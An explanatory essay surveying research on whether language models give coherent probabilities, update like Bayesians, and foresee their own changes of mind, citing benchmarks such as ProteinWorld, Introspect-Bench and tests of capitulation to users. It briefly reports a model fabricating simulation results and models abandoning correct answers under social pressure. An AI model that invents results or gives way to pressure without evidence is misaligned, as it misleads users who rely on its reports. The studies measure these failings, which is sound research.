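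Removing a contradiction between a model's answers can make an individual forecast worse. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a theorem that moving a set of incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set always improves their total Brier score. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The nearest coherent answers are 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the total score falls from 0.61 to 0.605, and if it doesn't, from 0.41 to 0.405. But if the event happens, the score for the event alone gets worse, rising from 0.25 to about 0.30. ArbitrageForecaster reports only one answer from each set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reported answer will improve. If models understand negated questions less well than ordinary ones, using the negation to adjust the original answer would mix a worse estimate into a better one.

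Incoherent answers are still a useful sign of error. In all seven models Potash tested, larger gaps between the direct answer and the weighted average went with larger errors in the direct answer. This is partly inevitable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Which estimate was more accurate depended on the model. When the gap was large, the weighted average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

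### When the evidence arrives

A model may say it would put the probability of a rate cut at 80% if unemployment passed 5%, but put it at only 60% after reading that this has happened. Its four original answers could be coherent even if it doesn't update as it said it would, like the forecaster in Weisberg's argument who expects to conditionalize but panics. Studies of actual updating therefore show a model the evidence and measure how much its probabilities change.

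Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with token probabilities. In one example, they measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare, both before and after it read that the speaker prefers "social observers". The observed update is the change in the log-odds of Austen over Shakespeare. The expected update comes from the model's own probabilities for the evidence:

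expected update = log [P(evidence given Austen) / P(evidence given Shakespeare)].

The two updates are equal for a conditionalizer. Imran and colleagues measured the correlation between them over 6,460 such comparisons and called it the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It tended to rise with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

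A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should could still have a perfect correlation. Every model moved too little. For the models with listed figures, the observed updates rose by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of expected update. At 0.48, a model that should move from 50% to 80% would typically move to about 66%.

I'm not sure how much of this is real underreaction. The probability of an exact phrase depends on many things besides the author. Random variation in the expected updates would flatten the slope, as noise in an earlier forecast does in the regressions on human forecasts. Imran and colleagues also tested only base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, so their figures may not apply to the models people use.

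Filbry and colleagues gave newer models a task with a known right answer. In their game, ProteinWorld, a model must identify which of eight invented proteins it has by choosing among six experiments. The game gives it a starting probability for each protein and the exact probability of each result. After every experiment it states new probabilities, which the researchers compare with those of an ideal Bayesian.

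Without reasoning, all five models updated badly. By the later experiments, they assigned the correct protein a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments would. With reasoning, the models that supported it came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian.

A harder version of the problem has no exact formula, so solving it requires simulations. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulations but had no way to run them, and it sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run code, it nearly matched the ideal.

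These results are compatible with Potash's finding about reasoning length. Some reasoning helps a lot in a task like ProteinWorld, which requires a long calculation, but that doesn't mean 7,000 tokens of reasoning are better than 500. ProteinWorld also supplies all the numbers, and Potash's models were nearly coherent on simple problems that did the same.

Filbry and colleagues also tested models on the game Twenty Questions, where each model had to supply the numbers itself. They asked each model how well each answer fitted each animal, and calculated from those judgments what it should believe after several answers. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its judgments for about ten questions. The other models also improved with reasoning, but less.

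Even a model with accurate information may not update consistently for long. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple programs to read a model's estimates, such as its estimate of an opponent's strategy, from its internal activity. These estimates were usually more accurate than the ones the model gave when asked, but they drifted away from Bayesian updating over many rounds.

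### Training models to be coherent

Linlu Qiu and colleagues developed Bayesian teaching, which fine-tunes a model to make Bayesian updates in tasks where evidence arrives in steps. The assumption behind such methods is that models update badly without them. Filbry and colleagues question this because, in their tests, some models came close to the ideal with reasoning alone.

Reasoning in a single chat doesn't address disagreements between chats, which Dragonevskiy argues ordinary training produces. Suppose half the writers of a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the casual ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim 70% after a formal question and 30% after a casual one. If the model traded at these probabilities, someone could buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents,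 sell it back for 70, and keep 40 cents. Although a text's style is evidence about its author, the style of a user's question isn't evidence about the claim. Training on more text of the same kind won't help, because nothing in the training compares the model's answers across styles.

Dragonevskiy therefore added a no-arbitrage penalty to the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The penalty equals the profit a trader could guarantee from the model's answers to a claim and its negation, or to the same claim in two question formats. In half the runs of the first experiment, the model became coherent by giving useless answers, either 50% for everything or extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but not with the facts.

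In the next experiment, he also penalized the model's Brier score on claims with known answers. The table compares the original model with one trained only to answer factual questions and one trained to answer them with both penalties added. The last two columns are averages over ten runs.

| | Original model | Facts only | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical guaranteed profit, negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
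| Average guaranteed profit, two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Training made the model far more coherent, but changed its accuracy by no more than the variation between runs. Some of the improvement on negation came from the Brier penalty, which by itself more than halved the profit there but did not reduce the disagreement between formats.

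The method worked less well on a version with 7 billion parameters, where accuracy on facts fell to about 51% in one of four runs. Dragonevskiy found that this larger model had looked coherent before he trained it partly because it was nearly certain of almost everything. A model can pass these tests by consistently answering 0% and 100%, or by always answering 50%. Dragonevskiy trained the models on negations and rewordings, so it remains untested whether the same penalty would make a model's direct answers agree with its conditional ones.

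LawZero, an organization that works on safer AI, has proposed a system, Scientist AI, aimed at that kind of agreement. As Potash describes it, a model called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, including possible explanations of the data, and training penalizes it when its probabilities for those explanations are inconsistent. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average its answers over explanations suggested by a second model. If training succeeded completely, both methods would give the same probability as a perfect Bayesian.

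LawZero's researchers introduced the averaging partly because they expect direct answers to be somewhat incoherent in practice. Potash's seven models had no training of this kind, and averaging over a hidden fact didn't generally make them more accurate. The average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

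## Can a language model foresee its own change of mind?

Language models seem somewhat able to predict where their own reasoning will lead, but they are bad at predicting when a user will talk them out of an answer. The evidence for both claims is indirect. A full test needs three numbers from the same model on the same factual questions, and most studies have collected only one or two.

### The three numbers

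Suppose a researcher asks a model for an immediate estimate of the probability that a city council will approve a new tram line this year, and it answers 0.30. In a separate chat, she asks it to predict the average probability it would give after reasoning at length, and it answers 0.45. She then has the model reason about the question in 20 separate runs, and its final answers average 0.60. The model would be reflectively consistent if these three numbers agreed, but they all differ.

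| Comparison | Values | What the gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer and forecast | 0.30 and 0.45 | The model expects a rise that it has not made |
| Forecast and reasoned average | 0.45 and 0.60 | The model misjudges where its reasoning leads |
| Immediate answer and reasoned average | 0.30 and 0.60 | Someone who has seen the runs can predict the change |

Only the gap between the immediate answer and the forecast is a failure of reflection. If the model has no reason to distrust its reasoning, its immediate answer should already match the forecast of 0.45. The researcher can find this gap without having the model do the reasoning.

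A model that forecasts 0.45 but later answers 0.60 has mispredicted its own answer. It could still be coherent if its immediate answer was also 0.45.

The gap between 0.30 and 0.60 may not be a mistake if it appears on only one question. The woman working out a digit of the square root of 101 will become certain every time she does the sums carefully, but her first credence of 0.1 wasn't a mistake, because she couldn't have known the result in advance. The researcher therefore needs many questions as well as many runs. If reasoning raises the model's answers by an average of 30 percentage points over 200 questions like the one about the tram, its immediate answers are too low, judged by its later ones.

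She also has to ask for the average later answer rather than the most likely one, because only the average should match the immediate answer.

A model can make its forecast agree with its immediate answer just by repeating that answer, which Christiano and colleagues call passing "by fiat". We can detect this by comparing the forecast with the answers the model gives after reasoning. Even if all three numbers agree, they may all be wrong, and we can find that out only by comparing them with actual outcomes.

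### Predicting the reasoned answer

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, came close to this test. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They had a model write 750 dilemmas and kept those on which three judge models strongly disagreed.

The model being tested first gave its probabilities of taking each action, without reasoning. In response to another prompt, again without reasoning, it predicted the probabilities that its "future self" would give after working through the dilemma step by step. It then reasoned through each dilemma ten times, and the researchers averaged the results.

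They measured the distance between answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. For example, if the reasoned probability of an action is 0.8, an immediate answer of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.19 and a prediction of 0.7 has one of 0.03. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were on average much closer to the reasoned answers than the immediate answers were.

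This looks like a failure of reflection. The model could estimate its considered view more accurately than it did when asked directly, so it seems it should have given the better estimate straight away.

However, reflection is a rule about credences, and these probabilities describe choices. A woman might know that she would lie to a friend if she had to answer at once but tell the truth if she had an hour to think. These predictions don't contradict each other, because they are about different situations. If she thinks the considered choice is better, she has a reason to make it now, but that reason comes from ethics or decision theory, not the laws of probability.

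Two less interesting explanations could also account for the result. One is caution. The divergence penalizes extreme answers heavily, so if GPT-5.2's immediate answers were more extreme than its reasoned ones, a prediction near 0.5 would score well without any foresight. When the reasoned probability is 0.6, an immediate answer of 0.95 has a divergence of 0.56, while a prediction of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.02. Counting how often the prediction moved in the right direction from the immediate answer would help rule this out.

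The other is that the prediction prompt may simply be a better prompt. Naphade and colleagues found that when a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, predicted its reasoned answer, its attention was spread more widely over the text of the dilemma. Copying this attention pattern into the run that gave an immediate answer reproduced about 24% of the difference between the two outputs. They suggest that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may be doing some of the thinking early rather than only forecasting its result.

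The same three prompts would work on forecasting questions. The probabilities would then be credences, and the outcomes would show whether the reasoned answers were accurate enough for the model to rely on.

### Earlier work on self-prediction

Much of the interest in this subject comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. The paper concluded that Llama had access to information about itself that an outside observer lacked.

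*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could do this by self-simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then reading off the feature in question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than others, but says these results don't prove that models are aware of their own processing.

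Which of these is right doesn't matter for foreseeing a change of mind, as long as the forecast is accurate. But self-simulation probably has a short range. A model may be able to compute the first word of its answer internally, but it can hardly do the same for several thousand words of reasoning. This fits with how Binder and colleagues' method failed on tasks with long outputs. The model predicting itself also did no better than the outsider at foreseeing whether it would switch its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" The accuracies were 74.5% and 76.5%.

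### Early signals of the final answer

A model's internal activity may reveal where its reasoning will end, even if the model can't report this itself. Researchers look for such signals with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular piece of information from that activity. They can also interrupt the reasoning and force the model to answer at once.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, an exam that mostly tests recall, both methods could often identify the final answer from the start of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved gradually.

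Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes detect a model's decision to use a tool from an internal signal before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that signal, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in the reasoning that followed.

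These findings mostly concern cases in which the model doesn't change its mind. If a forced answer at the start matches the final one, there was no change to foresee. The overall accuracy figures don't show whether a probe can tell in advance that the model is about to abandon its current answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that was correct for an old version of the programming language Python. The model then identified the question as being about a newer version, and the probe's reading changed along with the text, with no earlier sign of the change.

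Some decisions show little early signal of any kind. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that had to choose between acting and abstaining. The probe's score was the chance that, given one case of acting and one of abstaining, it would correctly tell which was which, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

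A model might at least be able to predict whether its reasoning will succeed. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that after only four tokens of reasoning about a mathematics problem, a probe could predict whether the final answer would be right, with a score of 0.84 on the same scale. Some of the probe's success came from telling hard problems from easy ones, since the score fell to 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. A model that could use this signal could estimate roughly how likely its later answer was to be right, but not what that answer would be.

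### How far will new evidence move it?

Predicting how one will respond to evidence also requires knowing how firmly one holds one's current credence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses may both give heads a 50% chance. If both started with no idea of the coin's bias, one more head should raise the first person's estimate to 60% and the second's to only about 51%.

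Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call this the weight of a belief and measure it as the number of new observations the belief is worth. They gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a sequence or as a count of heads and tails. They then added 16 tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. For an ideal observer, the old evidence is worth 64 observations in either form. For the models, it was worth 20 to 53 as a sequence and 9 to 151 as a count. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

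These differences strongly affect the model's next answer. Suppose an observer has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses, and only 4 of the next 16 are heads. An ideal observer would go from 50% to about 45%. An observer who gave the first 64 tosses the weight of only 9 would fall to 35%, and one who gave them the weight of 151 would fall only to 48%. Their first answers would not distinguish these observers, because all three would start at 50%.

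Li and colleagues think the models work out each answer afresh from the text in their context, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it. The wording of the question therefore also affects how the models weigh evidence. Qwen3-32B weighted a summary about five times as heavily as the sequence when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but slightly less heavily when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

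Reasoning largely solved the problem. When three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or a sequence. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the sequence.

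Li and colleagues leave open whether a model can predict its own weight. A simple extension of their experiment would test this by asking the model, before it sees the new tosses, what it would say if 4 of the 16 were heads. A model that keeps no count has little to base its forecast on unless it can reason first, in which case it can calculate the right answer and later give it. However, most questions outside a laboratory don't involve counts that a model could write down.

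### Being talked round

A user can change a model's answer without giving it any evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to argue 16 models out of five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship, or argued that a model can't know anything it has only read about, but gave no evidence against the facts themselves. Some models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after accepting that friends should trust each other. The newer models often held out longer, but the researchers found ways to make models reverse or suspend these judgments. They were looking for conversations that would change the models' answers, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

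Models don't seem to foresee that they will give in when a user disagrees. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often twelve models abandoned a correct exam answer when a user insisted on a different one, and compared the rates across school and university subjects. (The twelve include three large models counted twice, once with reasoning and once without.) They then asked each model to predict its own rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual rates, both for this test and averaged across all nine kinds of behavior in the study.

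| Source of the prediction | Giving way to a user | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| The same, asked about AI agents in general | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| The average behavior of other models | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The models did at least as well when the question wasn't about themselves. For harmful behavior, their predictions from a description were also 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models were not clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior.

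This seems to conflict with Introspect-Bench, where models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. But Introspect-Bench includes different tasks, such as guessing a word in one's own next answer, which a model may be able to simulate. Blandfort and Pawar's result on giving way to a user agrees with what Binder and colleagues found two years earlier with the question "Are you sure?"

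A record of past behavior helps a model predict its own changes of mind more than introspection does. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models how often they had given way on other subjects, the correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behavior rose from 0.03 to 0.38. Another model that read the same record predicted about equally well. Training four models on their own records also improved some predictions, but it changed how the models behaved, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

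If a model predicts that a user will persuade it to change its mind, it should judge that change by its source, as a person who expects to take a drug should. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a tenant must give two months' notice, and predicts that this will fall to 0.3 after a long argument with a user who offers no reasons. It should still report 0.8 now. But if it predicts that reading the law carefully would lower the probability to 0.3 on average, and its careful readings have been reliable, it should report 0.3 now.

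A user's objection can be evidence even without reasons, because users may object more often to wrong answers. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection should then lower the model's credence in its answer from 0.8 to 0.57. But the model should stay at 0.8 until the user replies, since there is a 72% chance that the user will not object, which would raise its credence to 0.89. Repeating the same objection four more times adds almost no evidence, so a further fall from 0.57 to 0.3 would be due to pressure. If the model knows that this user objects to everything, even the first objection should leave its credence at 0.8.

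A model's reasoning may not reveal which kind of change has occurred. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training. When a model accepted the document under one prompt and rejected it under another, its reasoning was nearly the same both times. The similarity score was 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the model gave the same answer twice and 0.14 for unrelated questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. The models' ratings of their own confidence were slightly more informative. For obscure facts, these ratings were related to whether the model had known the answer beforehand, but the relationship explained only about 2% of the variation.

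A more direct method is to separate the argument from the person making it. A researcher can put the user's points into a neutral document, show it to the model in a new chat, and compare the model's confidence afterward with its confidence at the end of the original conversation. Any further drop in the original conversation would be due to pressure, and a model that predicts this extra drop should not lower its present confidence to account for it.
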